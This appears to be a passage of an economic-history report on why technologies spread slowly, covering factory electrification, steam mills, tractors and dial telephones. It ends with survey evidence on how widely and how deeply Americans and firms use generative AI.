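Nearby hydropower is 1 for counties near hydropower and 0 for the rest. The county effect removes anything that helped all of a county's industries, such as a good river port, and the industry effect removes anything that helped an industry in every county, such as a new steelmaking process. The coefficient g measures how much further heavy users of power pulled ahead of light users in counties near hydropower than elsewhere. Each census year has its own estimate of g.

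By 1900 nearby hydropower had raised output per worker by 4% in an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs, relative to one at the 25th. This difference was absent in 1880, reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries also used more capital per worker and employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen, a larger share of production workers and a wider range of occupations.

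When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, as most earlier studies had done, no gain appeared until 1930. They attribute this to national figures combining the few places with cheap power, where factories gained early, with the many places without it. On this view, the long national lag was mostly the time cheap electricity took to reach the rest of the country. They conclude that high prices or a lack of supply held back adoption more than the need to reorganise did.

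The evidence is stronger for 1920 than for 1900. The main measure of access to hydropower relies on a 1912 map of plants, some of which may not have been running in 1900. With only the plants listed in the 1900 census, the results are much less precise but still show gains by 1920. The sizeable effect in 1900 is also a little surprising, because motors then supplied only about 5% of factory power nationally. Perhaps they supplied much more near hydropower, but the census recorded electricity use by both industry and area only in 1920.

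The method also can't explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. The estimated advantage of being near hydropower stopped growing after 1920, just as productivity began rising quickly across the country. If unit drive raised productivity by similar amounts everywhere in that decade, the industry and county effects would have absorbed the gain. Fiszbein and colleagues show that factories could benefit from cheap power within a decade or two, but their results don't refute David and Wright's explanation of the 1920s surge.

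### Which cotton mills delayed

The original census returns from individual factories no longer exist for this period, so most studies rely on industry totals. Damron instead used reports from North Carolina's labour department, which cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

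On average, electrified mills produced 13% more per worker than the others. Well-managed mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, so Damron also followed each mill over time. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10%, and their TFP by about 9%, relative to mills that did not. The electrified mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but this explained only a small part of the gain. They didn't become more likely to run night shifts, and there was no clear sign that they made better cloth. Damron infers that most of the improvement came from rearranging the machines, although the reports don't describe factory layouts.

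Partial electrification brought little benefit. Fully electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills with no electricity, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. This supports David and Wright's claim that old equipment limited what motors could do. This comparison is weaker evidence than the before-and-after one, because mills that electrified fully may have differed in other ways.

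Water-powered mills were slower to switch to electricity than steam-powered ones, since water cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place. Small mills were slower than large ones, which could spread the fixed cost of conversion over more output. A mill's earlier productivity made no difference to how soon it switched, so the late adopters were not simply the badly run mills.

Damron also studied factories in other industries. Those within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, while those between 30 and 70 km away were no more likely than those farther off. Access to money seems to have mattered too. In 1915 factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. The gap falls to 9 points within the same industry and to 3 points after accounting for capital invested. Corporations could probably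 raise more money, but firms planning large investments may also have chosen to incorporate.

The clearest evidence of how much old equipment mattered comes from new mills, which overwhelmingly opened with electric power after 1915. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. The same pattern appears between regions. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

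Gains of the size Damron found can't by themselves explain the growth in output per worker in the 1920s. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by about 25 percentage points that decade. If switching to electricity raised a factory's output per worker by 10%, the switches would have added roughly 2.5% across manufacturing, but output per worker actually rose 72%. Damron found a larger gain, about 25%, among factories in other industries that could be followed from 1915 to 1920, but even that would add only about 6%. Electricity could explain a large part of the growth only if factories that already had motors gained a great deal from changing to unit drive, or if new plants greatly outperformed converted ones. Both are plausible, but nobody has measured either gain across the country.

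### Dividing up the forty years

The causes of delay overlapped, so the years can be divided among them only roughly. The period from 1882 to about 1895 was electricity's formative phase as a source of factory power, and the three causes do not account for most of the delay in those years. Motors were still weak or costly to run, and the direct current that powered them was hard to send far. Westinghouse began selling an alternating-current motor suited to factories in 1892, and the large alternating-current plant at Niagara Falls opened in 1895.

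From then until about 1917, the main obstacle for many factories was the lack of cheap power. Large firms could get around this by building their own generating plants, and in 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Small firms often couldn't afford a plant, and many rented shaft power along with their floor space. They had to wait for the utilities, whose generating capacity doubled about every six years between 1899 and 1929. By 1919 purchased electricity ran 57% of factory motor capacity. Missing or expensive supply could therefore account for about twenty of the forty years for small firms far from hydropower, but a large firm near a waterfall might not have waited for power lines at all.

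Old equipment explains much of the delay after that. Steam engines driving machinery directly had a capacity of 12.0 million horsepower in 1909 and 11.5 million in 1919, even though the share of electric motors had doubled. Factories had mostly added motors without reducing their total steam capacity, which then fell by 40% in the 1920s. North Carolina's new mills were nearly all electric from about 1915, but a sixth of all its mills still used steam in 1926. Old equipment probably delayed the typical late adopter by about another decade after affordable power arrived.

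Reorganisation probably added the least to the delay. Factories near hydropower changed their workforce and equipment within about ten years. Machine makers took longer to redesign their tools for individual motors, from about 1900 into the 1920s, but utilities were still extending their lines during that time. Reorganisation seems to have affected the size of the productivity gain more than its timing, since cotton mills that only added electricity to their steam or water power were hardly more productive than mills without electricity.

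## Studies of steam engines, tractors and telephone exchanges

Several obstacles slowed the adoption of electric motors at once, so it is hard to say how long any one of them alone would have delayed factories. Steam engines, farm tractors and automatic telephone exchanges also took decades to replace what came before them. Economists have used the records of each to test a narrower explanation, that buyers delayed because waiting was cheaper, and in all three cases it often was. Mill owners had already paid for their waterworks. Early tractors were crude, and farm labour was cheap. The rest of the telephone company depended on the work its operators did.

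### Steam power before high pressure

Crafts used counts of horsepower and the cost of running an engine to estimate when steam began to affect British growth. The first cost below is for a mine engine, and the rest are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal. The last cost is for 1910.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Steam's share of all power | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
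|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 46% | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.0 |

Steam power only drew level with water power in 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, probably because of its cost (see the cost column). Watt's engines ran at low pressure. High-pressure engines did the same work with far less coal but needed better boilers. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used them early in the nineteenth century. In textile mills they weren't profitable until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell by about 60% with Watt's engine, by another 60% with the high-pressure engines of mid-century, and by 60% again by the early 1900s.

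Crafts measured steam's contribution to growth in two parts: the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by steam engines' share of national income, and the saving from cheaper power. At constant prices, a horsepower cost £3.9 a year less in 1910 than in 1870. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of national output. This added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth over the forty years.

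Steam, including railways, added only 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70. Railways supplied more than two thirds of the total in both of these later periods. The peak began about 80 years after Watt's patent, twice the delay usually given for electricity. These estimates leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in cities. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect appear even later.

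For most of this period, a manufacturer with good water power had little reason to buy a steam engine. In most places in the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water power until the 1850s.

### Mills that stayed with water

Many American mills went on using water after that. For *Gaining Steam* (2025), Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues collected the surviving census returns of individual factories for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. They studied 80,000 returns from flour and lumber mills, and matched mills from one census to the next by name, place and product. Mills are useful for studying the delay because a waterwheel and a steam engine turn the same machinery. An owner could switch to steam without reorganising the mill, so reorganisation can't explain much of the delay.

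At the start of the comparison, 29% of newly opened mills used steam, against 8% of surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier. By 1880 the shares had risen to about 47% and 12%. Like the steam mills that were slow to electrify, the established water mills would have had to abandon working equipment, in their case a dam and millpond that were fixed to the site and hard to sell. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost about two months' revenue, and that the abandoned waterworks made up 93% of this. They reach 93% by assuming that the waterworks had no resale value. That is reasonable for a dam, but if owners could recover some of the money, other switching costs must have made up a larger share.

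Old equipment does not fully explain the delay. The old mills closed quickly, and only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, but many of the new mills also used water power. Steam cut the cost of producing each extra unit by 9%, but its fixed operating costs were three times as high, so it suited large mills better than small ones. A small new mill would start with a waterwheel, and if the business grew, its owner would have to abandon the waterworks to switch to steam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in".

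In a model of the mills' decisions, steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 if switching is free and in 1877 if switching is impossible. The actual spread of steam was roughly halfway between the two, so the switching costs that owners faced probably delayed it by ten or fifteen years.

In the model, switching costs delay adoption most when the new technology has high fixed costs and low running costs. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated new technologies that half of all firms would eventually use, keeping the switching costs the same each time. A technology of this kind took 16 years to come close to its final share, because small new firms kept choosing the old technology. One with the same mix of costs as the old technology took 3 years, and one with low fixed costs and high running costs took 1 year. Hornbeck and colleagues point to cloud computing and large language models as recent technologies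 that small firms can use without a large fixed investment. By the same reasoning, a robot that a firm must buy and install resembles the steam engine, while one that it can hire by the hour should spread faster.

### Horses, wages and tractors

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors made up roughly 1% of the combined value of tractors and horses in 1910 and 93% in 1960, and their numbers grew fastest after 1940. The timing puzzled economists because, adjusted for inflation, a tractor cost about as much in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. Many researchers concluded that something, such as a lack of credit, was holding farmers back.

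Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were simply keeping their costs down. A farmer choosing between horses and a tractor must compare the full yearly cost of each, including the driver's wages. In the table below, which describes a hypothetical farm, the first row includes interest and loss of value for both options, plus feed and care for the horses or fuel and repairs for the tractor.

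| | Horses | Early tractor | Improved tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of animals or machine | $300 | $460 | $460 |
| Days of labour | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| Total cost at $1.50 a day | $540 | $580 | $520 |
| Total cost at $3 a day | $780 | $700 | $580 |

At $1.50 a day, the farmer is better off keeping horses than buying an early tractor. That changes if the daily wage rises above $2, or if manufacturers sell a better tractor for the same price. Real farm wages barely moved between 1910 and 1930 and halved by 1934, but they doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors also improved. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated quality from the prices, sales and features of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. Their index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so farmers could buy a much better tractor for the same price.

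Expected improvement is itself a reason to wait. Leaving out fuel and repairs, the cost of owning a machine for one year is:

yearly cost = price now - (1 - wear) × price next year / (1 + interest rate)

Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, loses 10% of its usefulness in a year, and the interest rate is 5%. If prices are steady, owning it for the year costs 1,000 - 900/1.05, or $143. If equally good new tractors will cost 10% less next year, the used one will be worth $810, and the yearly cost rises to $229. A machine that is improving quickly therefore has to save its buyer more to be worth buying now.

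Manuelli and Seshadri put the recorded wages, prices and interest rates into a model in which farmers always choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses and workers, and can rent whatever they need. The predicted number of tractors follows the actual S-curve closely. They then changed one input at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s than farms had. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the model predicts far too few tractors in every decade, and the shortfall is largest after 1940. Changes in the price of horses made hardly any difference, because buying the animals was a small part of the cost of using them.

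The model's fit in 1910 and 1960 is less impressive than its fit in between, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its settings to match the stocks of horses and tractors in those two years. They also averaged prices over five years, which makes the simulated farmers respond more gradually. The model does worse with horses, predicting a much steeper fall after 1940 than took place. Farmers therefore kept animals that a pure cost calculation would have retired, perhaps because they already owned them. National totals also can't rule out local obstacles. The economist Warren Whatley, for example, found that the organisation of tenant plantations discouraged tractors.

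The model takes the improvement of tractors as given and doesn't explain why it took so long. According to *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, early tractors were useful for only some kinds of farm work. They spread rapidly for that work, but for other work farmers had to wait for general-purpose models, which manufacturers did not make in large numbers until the 1930s. A farmer who still needed horses for half the year's work saved much less by buying a tractor for the other half.

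### Operators and the dial telephone

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and it replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to investigate why a large firm that had ample money and made its own equipment took so long to automate its exchanges.

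At a manual exchange, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. They also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers, dealt with emergencies and helped callers having trouble. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices on the assumption that an operator would handle each call. Automatic switching therefore required new telephones with dials, new directories, rewired exchanges, maintenance staff and different accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name. The company also had to use newspapers, radio and demonstrations to teach the public to dial.

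Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might reject a machine that does its task more cheaply than people do. Suppose the company spends 85 cents per customer when people do both the switching and the billing. Automating only the switching saves 10 cents but adds 15 cents because the machine fits badly with manual billing, so the total rises to 90 cents. Automating the billing as well saves another 10 cents and removes the 15-cent mismatch, so the total falls to 65 cents. The company gains only if it automates both tasks together, and it has to pay for each change in advance.

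Feigenbaum and Gross searched 26,000 newspaper pages and an AT&T list to find when cities switched to dial. They found 688 cities that had switched by April 1940, and compared telephone workers in smaller cities before and after the switch with those in cities that had not yet switched. Their estimates imply that the number of operators fell by about 36%, while the number of female clerks rose by about 10% and the number of electrical engineers by about 14%, so some of the operators' work evidently passed to other people.

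Interlocking tasks probably explain only part of the thirty years before AT&T began to automate. Small independent companies were already using Strowger's switches, but AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no real savings and no better service. Automatic equipment took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. The archives show how much had to change along with the switches, but not how many years each change took.

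After 1919, the size of the exchange mattered most. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q - 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers. In a large city, operators had to know more exchanges and reach more switchboard positions, and calls often passed through two or three operators. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections. On that assumption, a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least partly converted, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Small exchanges had to wait until the equipment improved or their towns grew, and more than 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940.

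AT&T automated its large exchanges first, but some of the earliest buyers of automatic exchanges were independent companies in the countryside, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. A machine's first customers are the ones for whom the old method works worst, which in AT&T's case were the big cities.

AT&T's engineers also complained about rising wages and a shortage of operators. But among cities of similar size, those where more young women had jobs did not convert sooner, which is some evidence that cheap labour was not the main cause of delay. Regulation is also an unlikely cause, because AT&T could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. In Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, the change from the first automatic exchange to the last manual one took 64 years and 79 years respectively.

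### Telling the explanations apart

Money already spent on older equipment, an immature product, cheap labour and tasks that depend on each other all produce the same flat start to an adoption curve. But they lead to different predictions about who adopts first and what makes adoption speed up.

| Cause of delay | What to look for | Best example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk equipment | New firms buy the machine while similar established firms keep what they have | American water mills |
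| Immature product | New firms avoid it too, until a better model arrives | British steam before 1840, early tractors |
| Cheap labour | Sales of the same model follow wages | Tractors after 1940 |
| Interlocking tasks | The machine brings little gain until buyers change other work as well | AT&T's exchanges |

New firms are the most informative to study because they have no old equipment to scrap. If they choose the new machine and older firms don't, the cause could be sunk equipment or interlocking tasks, since a new firm can also design its work around the machine. Studying firms whose old equipment has just worn out can distinguish between these causes. A miller whose dam had collapsed was nearly as free to choose steam as a new miller, whereas a telephone company with a broken switchboard would still have had to replace its customers' telephones and directories.

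If new firms also choose the old method, the machine may be too crude, or labour may be too cheap for the machine to save money. Comparing regions that have different wages but can buy the same model would help distinguish these explanations. So would tracking sales after a better model appears while wages stay the same. It is hard to separate these causes for tractors because quality and wages both rose in the 1940s. Small firms may avoid even a mature machine if its fixed costs are high, so they need to be considered separately.

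All of these delays can be explained without assuming that buyers were ignorant or stubborn. This does not show that every buyer chose well, since a national total can look right even if some farmers bought too early and others too late. A choice that is sensible for one firm can also be bad for the economy as a whole. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that each mill using steam made steam more productive for its neighbours, probably because local knowledge of engines grew. Millers had no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to adopt steam, so it spread more slowly than would have been best overall.

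If adopters wait because of costs, the length of the wait depends on how those costs change. Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that the S-curve for tractors resulted from how wages and tractor quality changed between 1910 and 1960, and is not a fixed property of the technology. A forecaster who applies the tractor's growth duration to an AI-driven machine therefore also assumes that the machine's quality and wages will rise about as slowly as tractor quality and wages did then.

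## Surveys of use, from the telephone to generative AI

Consumer products show how quickly a technology can spread when buyers face few of the obstacles that slowed factories and farms. A family buying a television, for example, doesn't have to replace a water mill or rearrange a production line. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, costs even less to try, because most people can use it free on a device they already own. More than 60% of working-age Americans were using it within four years of ChatGPT's release, but they use it for only about one working hour in twenty, and hardly ever for physical tasks.

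### Household products since the telephone

The table shows roughly when each product reached 10%, 50% and 90% of American households. The dates come from census, industry and polling figures based on different definitions of ownership. The smartphone row counts adults, and the later computer figures include tablets and smartphones.

| Product | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
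| Telephone | early 1900s | 1946 | 1970 | nearly 70 |
| Car | about 1915 | mid-1920s | about 2000 | about 85 |
| Television | 1950 | 1954 | 1962 | 12 |
| Computer | about 1985 | 2000 | about 2017 | just over 30 |
| Internet at home | about 1996 | 2001 | about 2021 | 25 |
| Smartphone | about 2008 | 2012 | 2023 | 15 |

Long series like these usually combine several sources. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* draws on more than a dozen, and its figures for refrigerators and washing machines switch from one source to another in 1992. A small bend in such a curve may therefore reflect a change of source rather than a change in adoption.

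The telephone and the car needed new networks. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every home, and many families gave up their telephones during the Depression. Car ownership rose from a tenth of households to half in little more than a decade, but the rest of its spread took until about 2000, partly because some city households do without a car. Television spread much faster. Most homes already had electricity when sets went on sale, and a single transmitter could serve a whole city. The internet at first used existing telephone lines, and smartphones used mobile networks that operators had already largely built.

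An invention could spread slowly even when the network it needed already existed. A home computer needed only an electric socket, but early models were expensive and most families had little use for one.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend to a similar set of household products. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% did not fall, so the acceleration came after the first 10% of households had adopted a product. The fit covers only products that reached 70%, which excludes failures. It also excludes the internet, which had not reached 70% by 2005, when the data end.

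### From ARPANET to online shopping

The internet began as ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department funded to connect research computers. Its first sites went online in 1969, and in 1983 it switched to the communication rules the internet still uses. Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the physics laboratory CERN, proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 and released it to the public in 1991. In April 1995 the US National Science Foundation closed NSFNet, its long-distance network, and the internet opened fully to commercial traffic.

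Internet use then grew quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which American internet use rose from 20% in 1997 to 60% in 2002. It took almost another two decades to reach 90%. Half of households had a connection in 2001, 32 years after ARPANET's first link but only six after the commercial opening in 1995.

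Shopping changed more slowly, as Census Bureau figures for online sales show. The shares are rounded.

| Year | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1% |
| 2005 | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 4.5% |
| 2015 | 7% |
| 2019 | 11% |
| 2020 | 15% |
| 2024 | 16% |

Between 2000 and 2019 the online share of retail sales doubled about every five and a half years. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed many shops, it rose by several percentage points within months, and it has grown slowly since. Shoppers could evidently switch faster than they had been. Total retail sales include cars and petrol, which people seldom buy online, so the share is much higher for goods such as books and electronics.

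Before online shopping could take a large share of sales, retailers had to put up buildings, hire staff and organise deliveries. They did most of this after half of households were already online. The number of Americans working in warehousing more than tripled between 2000 and 2022, though not all of that growth came from online shopping, since warehouses also supply ordinary shops.

### Counting the users of generative AI

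The most detailed figures on generative AI use come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey roughly 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. They define generative AI, name examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They modelled the wording on a question for workers in the government's 1984 Current Population Survey: "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" A second question covers generative AI use outside work.

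Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that overall use of generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, while use at work rose from 33.3% to 45.2%. In the latest wave, from August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts overall use at 60.8% and use at work at 40.5%. Use at work therefore fell by almost five points in one quarter, which is more than random sampling alone would usually produce, but one wave of an online panel is weak evidence that workers are giving up AI.

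People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology. To check, Bick and colleagues compared their results with those of the Pew Research Center, which recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The online survey found 29% later that year, so any bias was probably small.

At work, generative AI at first spread about as fast as the computer. In the 2024 surveys, about 27% of workers used it two years after ChatGPT's release, while 25% used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC. Outside work, AI use was much higher, at 34% compared with 5% for computers. The 25% figure overstates how fast the PC spread, because the 1984 question covered any computer and so included people at terminals connected to large machines that their employers had bought before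 1981.

The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put overall use in late 2024 at 39%. The version published in 2026 puts it at 45% and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. A difference of a few percentage points in measured use changed that conclusion. Later survey waves strengthen the new conclusion, since AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

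### Having used it and using it for hours

Surveys that ask about different kinds of use get very different results. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports a study by a technology industry association. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked American adults about their use in the past week. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) uses polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos. The table combines these results with the August figures from Harvard University's tracker.

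| Measure | Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used generative AI | November | 75% of adults |
| Used a language model in the past week | May | 65% of adults |
| Use generative AI for their job | August | 40.5% of workers |
| Use AI at least six days a week | August | 19% of adults |
| Working time spent using generative AI | August | 5.3% of hours |
| Working time saved | August | 2.1% of hours |

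Frequent use is growing quickly but is hard to measure. Edelman found that near-daily use had risen from 8% in March to 19% in August, while Wham reports daily use of 30% in November. Some of the difference may be real growth, and some may come from the questions or samples. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). That figure includes adults who had not used AI themselves but lived with someone who had.

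Narayanan's argument for slow diffusion relied on an early estimate that AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Later figures are higher. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows the share rising from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, then falling to 5.3% in the August wave. The increase partly reflects new measurements of the same period, because successive versions of Bick and colleagues' paper raised the range for late 2024 from 1–5% to 1–7%. Narayanan's number is out of date, but his point still holds. For an average worker on a 40-hour week, 5.3% is about two hours, and the reported saving is about 50 minutes.

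Most of the growth in hours came from new users, although the FRED Blog also concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 46% and the share of hours spent using it rose by 54%, so hours per user hardly changed. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that weekly hours among people who use AI at work had stayed flat.

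In their working paper, Bick and colleagues calculated that saving 1.4% of work hours could raise productivity by about 1.1%. At the same ratio, the latest saving would raise productivity by about 1.6%, if workers judge their savings correctly and use the time to produce more.

### Why firms report less use than workers

Official business surveys suggest that AI is much less common. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a survey by Bick and colleagues, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose respondents are senior managers, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force.

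All three results can be true at once. Suppose an economy has eight firms with 10 workers each and two firms with 160 each. Only the two large firms adopt AI, and half of their workers use it. Then 20% of firms have adopted AI, those firms employ 80% of workers, and 40% of workers use it. The real figures differ for other reasons too, since some employees use AI without telling their managers and some managers may exaggerate their firm's use.

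The wording of the Census question also affects the measured share of firms using AI. The bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it widened the question to any business function, which brings in a builder who uses a chatbot to write invoices. Allen therefore measures growth only up to September 2025, when the share was 68% higher than a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports on a 2026 survey of businesses in and around Missouri and Arkansas, most of which expected little or no change in staffing because of AI over the following year.

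### Offices, building sites and farms

The quarterly survey also gives results by industry and occupation. The first row below comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others from their companion series for professional services, the construction industry, farming and construction occupations. All the rows are based on the same question about using generative AI for one's job.

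| Workers | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 45% | 62% | 70% |
| Construction industry | 38% | 38% | 44% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Construction and extraction occupations | 43% | 31% | 34% |

The gap between offices and farms grew from 7 percentage points to 35 in under two years. The farming figures are unreliable, because farm workers are such a small share of the workforce that each survey wave probably includes only about fifty of them. In a sample that small, a true figure of 35% could easily appear as 25% or 45%. The steady rise in professional services is much better evidence than any quarterly change on farms.

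The 44% use rate in construction partly reflects office work, because the industry employs estimators, accountants and managers. The occupation figures, which leave out most of these office staff, are about ten points lower. A bricklayer who reports using AI may also be using it for paperwork, such as writing a price quote.

Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. Across four survey waves combined, from August 2025 to May 2026, 61% of the people who read documents for technical information used AI for it. No respondent reported using it to drive a vehicle to a work site, inspect electrical systems for defects or maintain medical equipment. Some of these zeros may be based on as few as 20 answers, so the true rates could be several per cent, but nearly all the least assisted tasks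 involve handling equipment or dealing with people in person.

AI use is low in some non-physical jobs too. Only 8% of receptionists use AI at work, compared with 14% of janitors. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but no single task has a usage rate above 70%.

The survey also misses much of the AI built into machines, because its definition covers only software that creates text, images, audio or video from prompts. A farmer whose sprayer uses a camera and a neural network to recognise weeds could truthfully answer no. The low figures for farming and construction therefore measure the use of chatbots and similar tools, and are almost no guide to how much AI is already in equipment.

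### Is AI the fastest-spreading technology?

Companies and researchers often describe AI's spread as the fastest in history, or close to it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, describe "unprecedented adoption speed". Their employer, Anthropic, sells AI models, but others make similar claims. Epoch AI calculates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six months more to reach 30%. On the trend for earlier household products, reaching 10% would have taken 8 years and reaching 30% would have taken 10.5.

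Surveys also show generative AI spreading faster than the internet or television did. Half of working-age Americans used it by the spring of 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took more than twice as long, counting from 1995, and television took about eight years, counting from 1946, when sets returned to American shops.

These times depend heavily on the start date. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, more than two years before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from GPT-3, AI took about six years to reach 60% of working-age adults, while the internet took about seven to reach 60% of people of all ages. But if AI gets an earlier start date, the internet should too, such as the web's public release in 1991, and AI is then well ahead again. For computers, Bick and colleagues start with the IBM PC of 1981, though three popular models went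 on sale in 1977. They say they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

Price is a more serious problem for the claim. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, and early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. By 2022 about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access, so ChatGPT's first users had already paid for nearly everything they needed. Appel and colleagues themselves attribute part of the speed of AI's adoption to this existing digital infrastructure.

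Other free apps are a closer match for ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in about two months. Epoch AI names the social network Threads and the game Pokémon Go as two that plausibly grew faster. Threads let people join with their Instagram accounts, so it could draw on an even larger base of existing users.

Physical products, like software, can spread rapidly. American car registrations grew a millionfold between 1895 and 1917, doubling about every 13 months on average (The FRED Blog, 2024). The early doublings were easy because the count started with a handful of cars, but the later ones required factories to make hundreds of thousands of cars.

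AI has also spread unevenly across the world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They agree that AI has spread faster than the PC, but say that probably less than 10% of the population uses it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, calls the pattern so far "totally normal" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). Vinsel argues that people hear about a tool, watch early users and keep it only if they find it useful. Adoption can be fast even when it follows these steps, since people can learn about a free website and try it in the same afternoon.

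The claim is true in a narrow sense. Among major technologies measured with comparable survey questions, generative AI reached half of American adults soonest after its first popular product came out. Nobody has shown that it was also the fastest to reach a given share of working hours, and people now use it for only a small share of them.

### From screens to physical industries

Fast uptake does remove one possible reason for delay, since tens of millions of people learned to use a new kind of tool within a few years, mostly without formal training. Bick and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, and that adopting it at work encourages people to use it elsewhere. A building firm whose staff already trust AI with drawings and schedules may be quicker to try an AI-driven machine.

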